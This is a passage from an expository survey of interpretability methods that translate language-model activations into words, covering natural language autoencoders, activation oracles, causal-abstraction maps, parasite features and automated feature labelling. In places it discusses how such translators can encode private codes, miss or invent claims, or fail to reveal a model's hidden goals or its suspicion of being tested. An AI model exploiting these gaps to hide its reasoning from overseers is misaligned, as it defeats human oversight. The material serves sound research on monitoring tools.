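Suppose each activation in the animal sanctuary's network has only two numbers, the first for coat thickness and the second for resemblance to a wolf. Let p swap the words "thick" and "thin".

| Animal | Activation | V writes | V′ writes | Reconstruction by either pair |
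|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | (9, 1) | thick-coated dog | thin-coated dog | (7, 3) |
| Arctic wolf | (9, 9) | thick-coated wolf | thin-coated wolf | (7, 7) |
| Greyhound | (1, 1) | thin-coated dog | thick-coated dog | (3, 3) |
| Arabian wolf | (1, 9) | thin-coated wolf | thick-coated wolf | (3, 7) |

In every row the squared error is 2² + 2² = 8. Always guessing the average activation, (5, 5), would give an error of 32, so both pairs eliminate three quarters of it, even though V's descriptions are all true and V′'s are all false. All 24 ways of assigning these four descriptions to the four activations have the same score, and nine of them give every animal a false description.

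The replacements don't have to be sensible English. The swap could turn "thick-coated dog" into a private code, nonsense that only R′ can decode. The derivation shows that the false pairs exist and score the same as the true one, but training may still be much more likely to find some pairs than others. Experiments on the round trip are needed to find out how much trained translators use such private codes.

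### What can break the tie

Ordinary language favours the true pair, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor start out as language models, and in the text they learned from, "thick" already means thick. The developers also train both parts on summaries of the input text first, and later penalise the verbalizer for moving far from the way it wrote at that stage. Šekrst and Geld credit these measures, not the reconstruction error, with keeping the descriptions in fluent English. The measures also make a complete swap of "thick" and "thin" unlikely. But a language model wrote the summaries from the text, without access to the activations, so they provide only a guess about what the target model is doing with the text.

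An independent reader is a more direct safeguard. Given V′'s description of the husky as a "thin-coated dog", the original R returns (3, 3). The squared error rises from 8 to 40 for the husky and for each of the other three animals, which is worse than guessing the average. But a truly independent reader is hard to find. A reconstructor that learned from V′ shares its code, so the reader has to learn from correct descriptions that someone else has written.

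Outside labels can expose a swap quickly. A single photograph of a husky that a keeper has labelled "thick coat" rules out V′. With more concepts, the number of labels needed depends on how the model arranges them. For ℓ yes-or-no concepts, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* estimates that matching a model's variables to human concepts may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples if the variables mix the concepts, but only a number proportional to ℓ if each variable corresponds to one concept. For 20 concepts, 2^ℓ is about a million. This favours conformity training, since translating a model that already keeps human concepts apart takes far fewer labels. But labels come only from cases that people can judge, so no number of them can separate ARC's two reporters.

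Researchers can use interventions to test a description without knowing the right one beforehand. If the description is that the network sends the husky outdoors because of its coat, a researcher can alter the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the coat and see whether the decision changes. But the researcher has to decide which part to alter, and if the method for finding that part is flexible enough, the experiment will succeed for any description.

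### A map that fits any algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, meaning a series of steps with named intermediate results. Researchers run the network on two inputs, take an intermediate result from one run and insert it into the other. They check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. A network rarely keeps such a result in a single entry of its activation, so they first apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts the activation into new variables. They replace one of these variables with its value from the other run, undo the conversion with φ⁻¹ and let the network continue. They train φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's, and the score is the percentage of replacements after which the outputs match.

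Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if there is no limit on φ, because almost any algorithm for a task will then match almost any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer preserves enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
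- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions φ can work like an enormous lookup table. It can identify the inputs from their activations and arrange the new variables so that every exchange produces an activation with the required output, regardless of how the network actually solves the task. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting.

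Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, then stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate result, which is whether the giver was named first or second. The researchers tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly even when their weights were random. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000, but with the most complex map, the algorithm matched it almost perfectly throughout training.

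A flexible map can also obscure where a network represents something. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to check whether two pairs of inputs both contain equal inputs or both contain unequal ones. With linear maps, the score fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the intermediate results were no longer easily accessible there. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

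The maps had limits in practice. One algorithm for the comparison task, which copies the first input and computes the rest in a single step, never scored much above 50%. The researchers think their maps were too small for it. A map trained on one set of names also did badly on sentences with new names, so testing a map on inputs that differ substantially from its training data can expose some false matches.

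### What a simpler map buys, and what it assumes

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but can't act as lookup tables. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the largest model was fully trained, so their score roughly followed the model's real ability. This remedy assumes that the network encodes the relevant information linearly, which isn't true of every feature. Researchers may therefore miss a real mechanism if they insist on linear maps, or find one that isn't there if they allow nonlinear ones. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks, which is the dilemma their title refers to. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they can learn part of the task themselves.

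*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses English verbs to demonstrate another kind of false match that linear maps can produce. An English verb agrees with its subject in number but not in gender. Suppose one direction in a model's activations records the subject's gender, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and doesn't affect the verb. A second direction controls the verb, which is plural when the value is above zero. "The man next to the counter" might have the values (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" (+1, −0.5), and the model correctly continues both with "is".

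Now a researcher chooses the diagonal halfway between the two directions and gives the man's activation the woman's value along it. This adds 1 to both coordinates, so the activation becomes (0, 0.5) and the model writes "are". The model doesn't use the subject's gender to choose the verb's number, but this change makes it appear to, because the diagonal combines a direction that carries gender with one that controls the verb and normally responds to something else. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They proved that an invertible linear map can always create one if two such directions exist and separate the inputs clearly enough, and that a pure rotation can do so under stricter conditions.

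The researchers found the gender feature in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. That feature was implausible from the start, but their other main example seemed plausible. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that a language model adding two-digit numbers keeps track of whether to carry a one. If Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, does this, then inserting "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers trained a map that controlled the answers in this way. When they inspected it, they found that one direction separated the sums that need a carry from those that don't, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer.

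Deleting both directions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at 99.1%. The feature could control the model's answer, but its addition hardly depended on it. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this evidence is strong but not conclusive. They could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, though such shifts have nothing to do with carrying.

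The philosophical paper *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that in a minimal sense every network may implement every algorithm, since even a contrived map gives real control over the output. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can say whether the two pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. If the child does this by judging each pair "same" or "different" and comparing the judgements, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. An explanation that works only for the original shapes and faces misses this ability.

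This is a reason to prefer maps that use the network's own variables, because they are more likely to work on new inputs. It doesn't provide a final test, because the result depends on which new inputs researchers try, as with the shaved husky.

### Formal definitions of a correct translation

Two papers define what a translation has to preserve. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* imagines a person with a knob for each human concept and a display of the machine's variables. The colour knob, for instance, changes the colour of an object in a picture. If the person can see which variable responds and can anticipate how, they can give it the concept's name. The paper calls a set of machine variables aligned if each of them satisfies

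Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ),

where Mⱼ is a machine variable, G_π(j) is the one human concept it responds to, and Nⱼ is random noise. The function μⱼ must, on average, either rise steadily or fall steadily as the concept increases.

For example, a variable that gives a metal object's temperature in Celsius and another that gives it in Fahrenheit are both aligned with temperature. A variable that mixes colour and shape isn't aligned with either, because it changes with both. A variable that depends only on temperature also isn't aligned if it scrambles the order, so that 10, 20 and 30 degrees produce the values 3, 1 and 2. A looser definition lets groups of variables match groups of concepts, so a machine may record a position as an angle and a distance while a person thinks of it as left-right and up-down.

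The definition of alignment guarantees that a person can learn what a variable means, but not that its existing label is right. For example, a coat variable whose values fall as the coat gets thicker is still aligned. Someone who could turn a knob to change the coat would notice the reversal at once, but someone who only read the label "thickness" would get every animal wrong. The paper also distinguishes alignment, which is about how the translator's concepts relate to the person's, from faithfulness, which is about how they relate to the model's internal state. A translator can therefore be unfaithful, misreporting the model, even if it uses words exactly as its readers do.

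*Foundations of Interpretable Models* compares two routes to an answer. A person can let the model produce its output and then translate that, or translate the input and work out the answer themselves. If m is the model, h the person's reasoning and τ the translation, both routes must lead to the same result:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

In a dataset of only zeros and ones, a model that detects even digits receives a picture of a blue zero. Its output translates as "even". A person given the translated features "not a one" and "not red" also concludes that the digit is even. Each word must also keep applying to the same objects, so "red" can't be translated as "unum", Latin for "one", because a red zero isn't a one.

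A translation may be right on every input anyone tests and wrong on another, because there are too many possible inputs to check them all. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images, or about 10³⁰. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* suggests checking combinations of a few concepts instead. This requires far fewer checks, but it is reliable only if the concepts preserve everything in the image that matters for the task.

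A translation can also satisfy the definition when the model's labels are swapped. In one of the paper's examples, a model's variable "unum" ("one") is active for zeros and its variable "nulla" ("none") is active for ones. A translator that renders "unum" as "zero" passes because the two routes still agree that a zero is even. But a reader who trusts a Latin dictionary would think the model had mistaken the zero for a one. The paper concludes that data alone may not determine the right labels, and suggests using a probe to match each variable with the closest human concept and then correcting the variable's name.

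### When no consistent mapping exists

In the cases so far, a correct translation existed, even if the data weren't enough to identify it. But in concept frustration, no way of matching the model's concepts to existing human ones preserves all the relations between them.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* has an example close to this. People know that heating a metal object changes its colour. A model has one variable that correctly records the object's temperature and another that correctly records its colour, but neither variable affects the other. The labels "temperature" and "colour" give the right readings for any photograph. But if a researcher raises the temperature variable, the colour variable stays the same, although someone relying on the labels would expect it to change. Swapping the labels would make the readings wrong and still leave the variables unconnected,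 so no translation that uses only these two words can get the causal relations right.

More labelled photographs wouldn't fix this failure, but a longer description might. "The colour in this photograph, which the model doesn't connect with temperature" is accurate, and someone who needed it often could coin a word for it, as Hewitt and colleagues recommend. The example therefore rules out a word-for-word translation, but not every translation. It also shows how a translator can mislead even when none of its readings is false, because people bring their own knowledge of how temperature and colour are related.

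### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld make a related criticism of natural language autoencoders. They argue that a good reconstruction proves only that a description identifies the activation, not that it is right about what the activation does. Similarly, a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick the person out of a line-up without knowing anything about what the suspect did that night.

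Suppose a description links a state to apologetic words and adds that the model is softening bad news. If the added claim doesn't affect the reconstruction, deleting it leaves the score unchanged. If the claim brings the reconstruction closer to the activation, the score rises, whether or not the claim is true. A false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class could therefore score as well as the true one if it moved the reconstruction to much the same place.

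An independent reader who had never seen the verbalizer's output would expose swapped labels but not this mistake. Every word can have its ordinary meaning, and the part about apologetic words can be true. The reader might rebuild the activation from that part and ignore the false claim about its purpose.

A description can also be true but leave out the role a feature plays in the model's computation. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 activated a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". Both "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" identify Texas. Šekrst and Geld imagine a reconstructor that recovers only Texas from either phrase and so scores them equally. But only the first phrase hints at how the model got from the question to its answer. To confirm that the model used the Texas feature in this way, researchers had to replace it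 with one for California, which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

The best reply is that claims about a state's role sometimes make a difference. When the developers of natural language autoencoders edited such a claim and steered the target model with the resulting change in the reconstruction, the model's behaviour changed to match the edit. Šekrst and Geld accept this evidence but attribute it to the steering. The reconstructor produced a different activation from the edited words, and only the model's behaviour showed what that activation did. They are right that the reconstruction score did not show this. But the reply still weakens their criticism in practice, because the tool that writes an unsupported claim also provides an easy way to test it.

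Šekrst and Geld propose a routine check in which a researcher edits the claim about the state's role and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and the report should mark it as unverified. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. This works well for specific predictions, such as which word the model will rhyme with. It is much harder for claims about hidden goals, because several states might respond to the same steering in the same way. Unless researchers planted the goal themselves, they also have no correct answer to compare with, and Šekrst and Geld point out that these are the cases for which developers most want such a tool.

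## How the translators are built

Where false labels and unsupported claims can enter a translator depends on how its builders link activations to words. A linear probe learns this link from labelled examples. A natural language autoencoder starts from summaries that another language model wrote without access to the activations. Some translators choose from a fixed list of terms, and others generate free text.

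### Choosing from a fixed list

The simplest translators measure how strongly an activation expresses one concept. Researchers can find the concept's direction by fitting a probe, or by averaging activations over inputs that have the concept and over matched inputs that don't, then subtracting one average from the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared a prompt telling Claude that it was being tested with a matched control prompt. They used the resulting direction to push the model towards or away from suspecting a test, but the dot product of a new activation with such a direction can also measure how strongly that activation expresses the concept.

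Subtraction isolates the concept only if the two sets of inputs differ in nothing else. If the keepers had photographed every thick-coated animal in snow, their "thick coat" direction would partly represent snow. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) add that methods based on curated examples can find only concepts that someone chose beforehand.

A language model's own tokens can serve as a larger vocabulary. To choose its next token, the model multiplies its final activation by a matrix that gives every token a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This assumes that the earlier layer encodes information in the same form as the last one. A more recent tool, the J-lens, estimates how changes at the earlier layer affect the last layer on average, and uses this estimate to convert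 the activation into the last layer's form.

Both lenses list single tokens, so they can't name a concept that takes two. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. A model that completes it with "event horizon" should represent "black hole" as an intermediate step, but the J-lens can list only "black", which ranks eighth. Their tool, Concept Lens, gives the model the original sentence and has it expand tokens like "black" into phrases. It then puts each phrase in a fixed prompt before an unrelated sentence about the capital of France, and builds a direction for the phrase from the activations on that sentence. It ranks the phrases by how closely their directions match the original activation. Only this comparison ties the answer to the activation, because the model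 could produce "black hole" from the original sentence alone.

### Writing and scoring labels automatically

A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of directions, which someone then has to label. There can be millions of them, too many for people to examine one by one. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system in which language models write the labels and help score them.

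*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used a version of this system on crosscoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. For each direction, the researchers collected passages on which it was active and divided them into thirds by how strongly it was active. Llama 3.3 70B read ten passages from each third and wrote a label. To score the label, the researchers took ten new passages from each third and tested whether the label could distinguish them from passages on which the direction was inactive. They made the test harder by choosing inactive passages with similar meanings. The label "winter" would easily separate a passage about huskies in snow from a recipe, but not from a passage about skiing.

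Another kind of score measures how well a label predicts the direction's activity. A language model called a simulator reads the label and a new passage, then estimates how active the direction is on each token. The score is the correlation between the estimated and actual activity. In the invented example below, the direction responds to anything associated with cold climates.

| | The | husky | slept | in | snow |
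|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Estimate from the label "dog breeds" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate from the label "cold climates" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

"Cold climates" has a perfect correlation of 1, because correlation ignores the scale of the estimates. But "dog breeds" still reaches 0.875, even though it is the wrong description of what the direction tracks. That description would do much worse on a passage about greyhounds, so the score depends heavily on which passages the researchers choose.

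Both methods score a label using only the text on which a direction is active, so even a perfect score does not show how the model uses the direction.

### Borrowing another model's labels

Every new model normally needs its own sparse autoencoder and labels, which typically means processing billions of tokens. Puri and colleagues tried to avoid this work by reusing labels from a model that researchers had already studied. Their "Concept Atlas" is the set of labelled sparse-autoencoder features for the small model Gemma 2 2B.

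They ran the same 500,000 texts through Gemma and a new model. For each text, they recorded the highest value that every feature reached anywhere in it. This produced two tables, A_c for the atlas and A_s for the new model, with a row for each text and a column for each feature. They then looked for the matrix T that best converts one table into the other:

minimise ‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖² subject to T Tᵀ = I.

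The condition allows T only to rotate or reflect the space, so T can't stretch some directions to improve the fit. Puri and colleagues also tried less restricted methods, such as ordinary linear regression.

Each row of T describes one of the new model's features as a mixture of atlas features. If the atlas contained only "cold climate" and "wolf", the row (0.8, 0.6) would describe a feature that is mostly about cold climates and partly about wolves. A researcher can also start with a concept and search for features that match it, using cosine similarity to measure how closely two directions agree. The query "cold climate" is the list (1, 0), and its cosine similarity to this row is 0.8. When Puri and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for "chess", one of the best matches was active on a passage that began "White goes for a tactical blow".

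The method reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by a factor of ten to a hundred. It assumes that models encode concepts roughly as directions and that different language models learn broadly similar concepts. Kim and Hewitt would expect the second assumption to fail for the concepts they care about most. If the new model has a concept that Gemma lacks, the atlas has no label for it, but T will still describe it as a mixture of existing labels. Any mistakes in those labels, which language models wrote from example texts, also carry over.

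### Putting an activation into a prompt

Language models can already write English, so one option is to insert an activation into a model and ask the model what it means. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, do this without any training. A researcher runs the target model on a text and saves one activation. The researcher then prompts the model to describe a placeholder token, overwrites the model's internal state at that token with the saved activation, and takes the continuation as the translation.

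This assumes that a model can read its own activations when they appear in an unfamiliar place, which it was never trained to do. According to Barez and colleagues, later methods try to solve this mismatch by training the reader. An untrained reader's learned word associations can also override the information in the inserted activation, according to Gong and colleagues. The description may still be fluent, because its fluency comes from the model that writes it.

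### Training on questions and answers

Training a model to read activations requires activations paired with correct descriptions, and nobody has a collection of these. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) generates a substitute. They place an instruction, such as telling an assistant to talk like a pirate, before an ordinary conversation, run this text through the target model and save activations. GPT, OpenAI's language model, then writes questions about the instruction, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and answers them. A copy of the target model, the decoder, receives the activations and a question, and learns to produce GPT's answer.

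Some of the activations come only from the conversation after the instruction, so the decoder must learn to find traces of the instruction in them. But GPT writes the training answers from the instruction, without seeing any activations. If the instruction is to talk like a pirate, and the activations from a user's message about the weather contain no trace of it, training still rewards the decoder for answering "like a pirate", which it could only guess.

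Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a decoder that could answer any question, so they trained on a wider mixture of tasks:

- Questions about hidden instructions, from the LatentQA data.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as "Is this sentiment positive?"
- Predicting between one and 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations.

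The last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. In total, the researchers used about a million examples, with activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. They trained only small additional matrices and left the oracle's original weights unchanged, so training took little computation. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with eight billion parameters, took ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Training one for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on the newer H200.

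The oracle's prompt states which layer the activations came from, then contains a placeholder for each activation and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The formula rescales the inserted activation v to the length of h before adding it to h. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a v of (0, 20) becomes (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) gives the same sum, so the oracle receives information about the direction of v but not its length. Pan and colleagues replaced h instead of adding to it, but Karvonen and colleagues found that replacement made activations grow excessively during training.

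An oracle is useful for safety only if its training on questions with known answers generalizes to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a model has a hidden goal. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes two ways an oracle could give a good answer without reading such a goal. Because it is trained mostly to predict nearby tokens, it may work out roughly what the text was and paraphrase it. It may also solve the problem itself, since it is a capable language model.

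The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian could simply give a plausible reply. An oracle also won't report the user's nationality unless someone asks about it.

Researchers continue to revise how they build activation oracles. *Building better activation oracles* trains the oracle on text that the target model wrote and gives it activations from more layers. It reports only marginal improvements in capability, but the new oracles are considerably more convenient to use.

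### Passing the answer through a few concepts

It is hard to tell which part of an activation led an oracle to its answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make this traceable by inserting a small list of concepts between the activation and the answer. Their encoder turns an activation a into

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b).

The matrix W_enc and the offset b give the activation a score on each of 32,768 learned concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_emb converts the result back into a list of numbers, which a decoder takes as input alongside a question. The decoder is also a copy of the target model with small additions. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

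Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes the first 32, and the encoder compresses its activations on the last 16 of these. The decoder then predicts the 16 tokens that follow. This stage needs no labelled data, but many concepts become inactive, nearly a third of them in one run of 72 million tokens. The researchers therefore added a term to the loss that nudges inactive concepts towards activations they almost match, which kept more than 90% active.

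In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. The answers come from a dataset of conversations in which the model's replies to several questions consistently revealed the same assumption. This ties the labels more closely to the model's behaviour than GPT's answers in LatentQA do. The first stage is tied less closely to that behaviour, because the decoder learns to predict the real text rather than the target model's own predictions. The researchers also tried training on the model's predictions and found that it worked slightly worse.

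A reader who doubts an answer can look up the concepts behind it, which have automatically written labels. But the decoder can receive up to 256 active concepts from a 16-token passage, and their labels aren't always helpful. In one example, the question was whether the model assumed that its user was male. The relevant concepts included one labelled as the name "Luis" and another as the token "Jeff", although the user had asked about hormonal imbalances. Perhaps both concepts track maleness and the labels are too narrow, but a reader can't tell from the labels alone. The decoder can also add its own inferences to what the concepts contain.

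### The round trip of a natural language autoencoder

All of the trained free-text designs so far need prewritten answers or text that the decoder can predict. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead gets most of its training signal from the activations. Its reward depends on how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, as in Wentworth's idea of translating a text into Korean and back.

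The verbalizer is a copy of the target model with a fixed prompt. The prompt describes it as a researcher investigating activations and instructs it to write four or five snippets of text describing the activation it is given. The activation replaces a token's embedding at a marked position in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length one, which discards its original length, as activation oracles also do. They then multiply it by a constant, which in the open models is much larger than the length of a typical embedding. They suspect that this helps the activation pass through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged and reach layers that can interpret it.

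The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside a prompt that begins "Summary of the following text" and produces an activation at the prompt's last token. Šekrst and Geld explain that this activation can't be the final answer because the reconstructor has read a description, whereas the target model was reading the original text, so their activations lie in different regions of the space. A learned matrix and offset map the reconstructor's activation into the target model's region.

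Training minimises the reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R is the reconstructor, z is a description sampled from the verbalizer, and the average runs over many activations h. To make this number easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 is perfect.

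FVE can be high even when one property is completely lost. Suppose the first number in the sanctuary network's activations records coat thickness and the second records signs of illness. For simplicity, this example leaves out the rescaling. The average activation is (5, 1).

| Animal | Activation | Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Error when guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
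| Healthy husky | (8, 0) | thick coat | (8, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| Sick husky | (8, 2) | thick coat | (8, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy greyhound | (2, 0) | thin coat | (2, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| Sick greyhound | (2, 2) | thin coat | (2, 1) | 1 | 10 |

The FVE is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, but the descriptions never mention illness. Coat thickness accounts for most of the score because it varies more than illness does. If a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its activations only slightly, a verbalizer could also leave that out with only a small drop in FVE.

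### The warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give both parts of the translator a warm start by first training them on examples with known answers. Without it, training would begin with two plain copies of the target model, and the verbalizer would write nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of an embedding. In some early runs without this preparation, the text stayed garbled even as FVE rose.

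The researchers cut texts off at random points and save the target model's activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then writes a summary of each shortened text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This stage typically brings the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to between 0.3 and 0.4.

The prompt for these summaries asks Claude for the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting the next words, and for what that model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. For example, one text about the arrest of Korean officials in 1519 breaks off in the middle of a name, at "Annals of the Jos". Claude first notes that the name of the dynasty, Joseon, needs completing. It also notes the formal style of a chronicle and expects an account of the next day's cabinet meeting.

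Claude can only guess at the target model's thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant, since Claude might have more preconceptions about an assistant's thoughts, but they did not study the problem carefully. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings persists through the rest of training, and some of Claude's assumptions about how models think may persist too.

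### Reinforcement learning and the penalty

After the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two parts together. Each step has three stages:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from those descriptions, and its weights move slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
3. The verbalizer receives a reward for each description, which is higher when the reconstruction is closer, and becomes more likely to write descriptions like the best ones.

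The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression because its error changes smoothly with its weights. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward, because it outputs separate words, which can't change smoothly. For their open models, the researchers used GRPO, a method that compares different descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3, so GRPO makes the first description more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the other two roughly as they were.

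GRPO scores each description as a whole. When training reinforces a description that contains three useful claims and a false one, it reinforces all four. A false claim that often harms reconstruction should become rarer over many steps, but one that has no effect on reconstruction can persist indefinitely.

Nothing in the reward requires the text to be readable, so the researchers subtract a penalty,

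β · D_KL(V ‖ V_init).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token have moved from those it had just after the warm start, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty discourages strings of random characters, which would have been very unlikely just after the warm start, but does little to discourage false statements in the style of Claude's summaries, which would not have been.

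The researchers also replaced the squared error in the reward with its logarithm for Gemma 3 27B, because a few unusually long activations produced very large errors. They now rescale all activations, so the logarithm is no longer needed for this. In informal experiments, removing it improved the writing at the same FVE but slowed training.

An NLA might also do well by repeating the original text, as Wentworth's two systems could cheat by copying the instructions. The verbalizer can't copy everything, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts, but it does sometimes quote whole sentences. It could also infer something from the activation that the target model never worked out, and include that in the description.

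FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes many more steps than the last. The NLAs for three Claude models each read a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model and reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. An open NLA for Qwen2.5-7B has an FVE of 0.752 according to its model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, though this was measured on its training data. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used the original recipe on Qwen3-8B as a baseline, with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and eight descriptions per activation, then modified the recipe to read several layers at once.

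### Earlier and parallel versions

Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a decoder that turns activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B into at most 128 tokens of text, and an encoder that turns the text back into an activation. The decoder first trains on about 50,000 examples of the kind used for activation oracles, which teach it to answer questions and predict surrounding tokens rather than imitate Claude's summaries. It then trains for 4,000 steps with GRPO, writing four descriptions of each activation. The reward is the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations, and the penalty keeps the decoder close to the original Qwen model.

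Chalnev thinks this reward encourages the wrong thing. Because the encoder is a modified copy of the target model, the easiest way to make it produce the right activation is often to give it text similar to the original. The decoder's output therefore tends to read like a guess at that text. For a story in which Alice gives Bob some apples, it wrote about Sarah giving away marbles. The Claude-written warm start may make the output of Anthropic's verbalizer read less like such a guess and more like analysis, but the reward is essentially the same.

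The idea predates both projects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt independently proposed a similar design, the "Consistency Lens", in 2023. Roger later advised the NLA project.

### What an NLA costs

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is several times the 90 hours that Karvonen and colleagues needed for an oracle that reads a much larger model, even allowing for the faster chips they used. *qwen3.6 27b nla rl*, a model card from another developer, reports more than seven minutes per training step on six of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The developer also penalised descriptions longer than 192 tokens.

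Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Translating every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate much longer transcripts this way. Analysts therefore have to choose which tokens to read, and may miss a thought that appears at one they skipped.

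Developers can reuse an NLA on lightly modified versions of its target model instead of training a new one for each. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the NLA loses little FVE when reused this way. An NLA can also label the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Lin and Chanin (2026) of Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, fed such directions into a verbalizer and sometimes got reasonable labels. This method doesn't require choosing example passages or writing a labelling prompt, but they can't explain why it works.

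### The designs compared

| Design | Vocabulary | Supervision | What it can miss | Where it could invent content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept direction | One chosen property | Labelled or matched inputs | Every property nobody chose | The direction may track something that accompanies the property |
| Logit lens and J-lens | Single tokens | No labels; the J-lens estimates effects on the last layer | Concepts longer than one token | Some token always ranks first, however poor the match |
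| Concept Lens | Phrases the model proposes | Light calibration for each model | Phrases the model doesn't propose | Proposals may come from the prompt |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned directions with written labels | Reconstruction, then example passages for labelling | Features outside its dictionary | The labels |
| Atlas-Alignment | Another model's labels | The same texts run through both models | Concepts the labelled model lacks | Forced matches and inherited labelling errors |
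| Patchscopes and SelfIE | Free text | None | Whatever the model can't read in an unfamiliar position | Familiar word associations |
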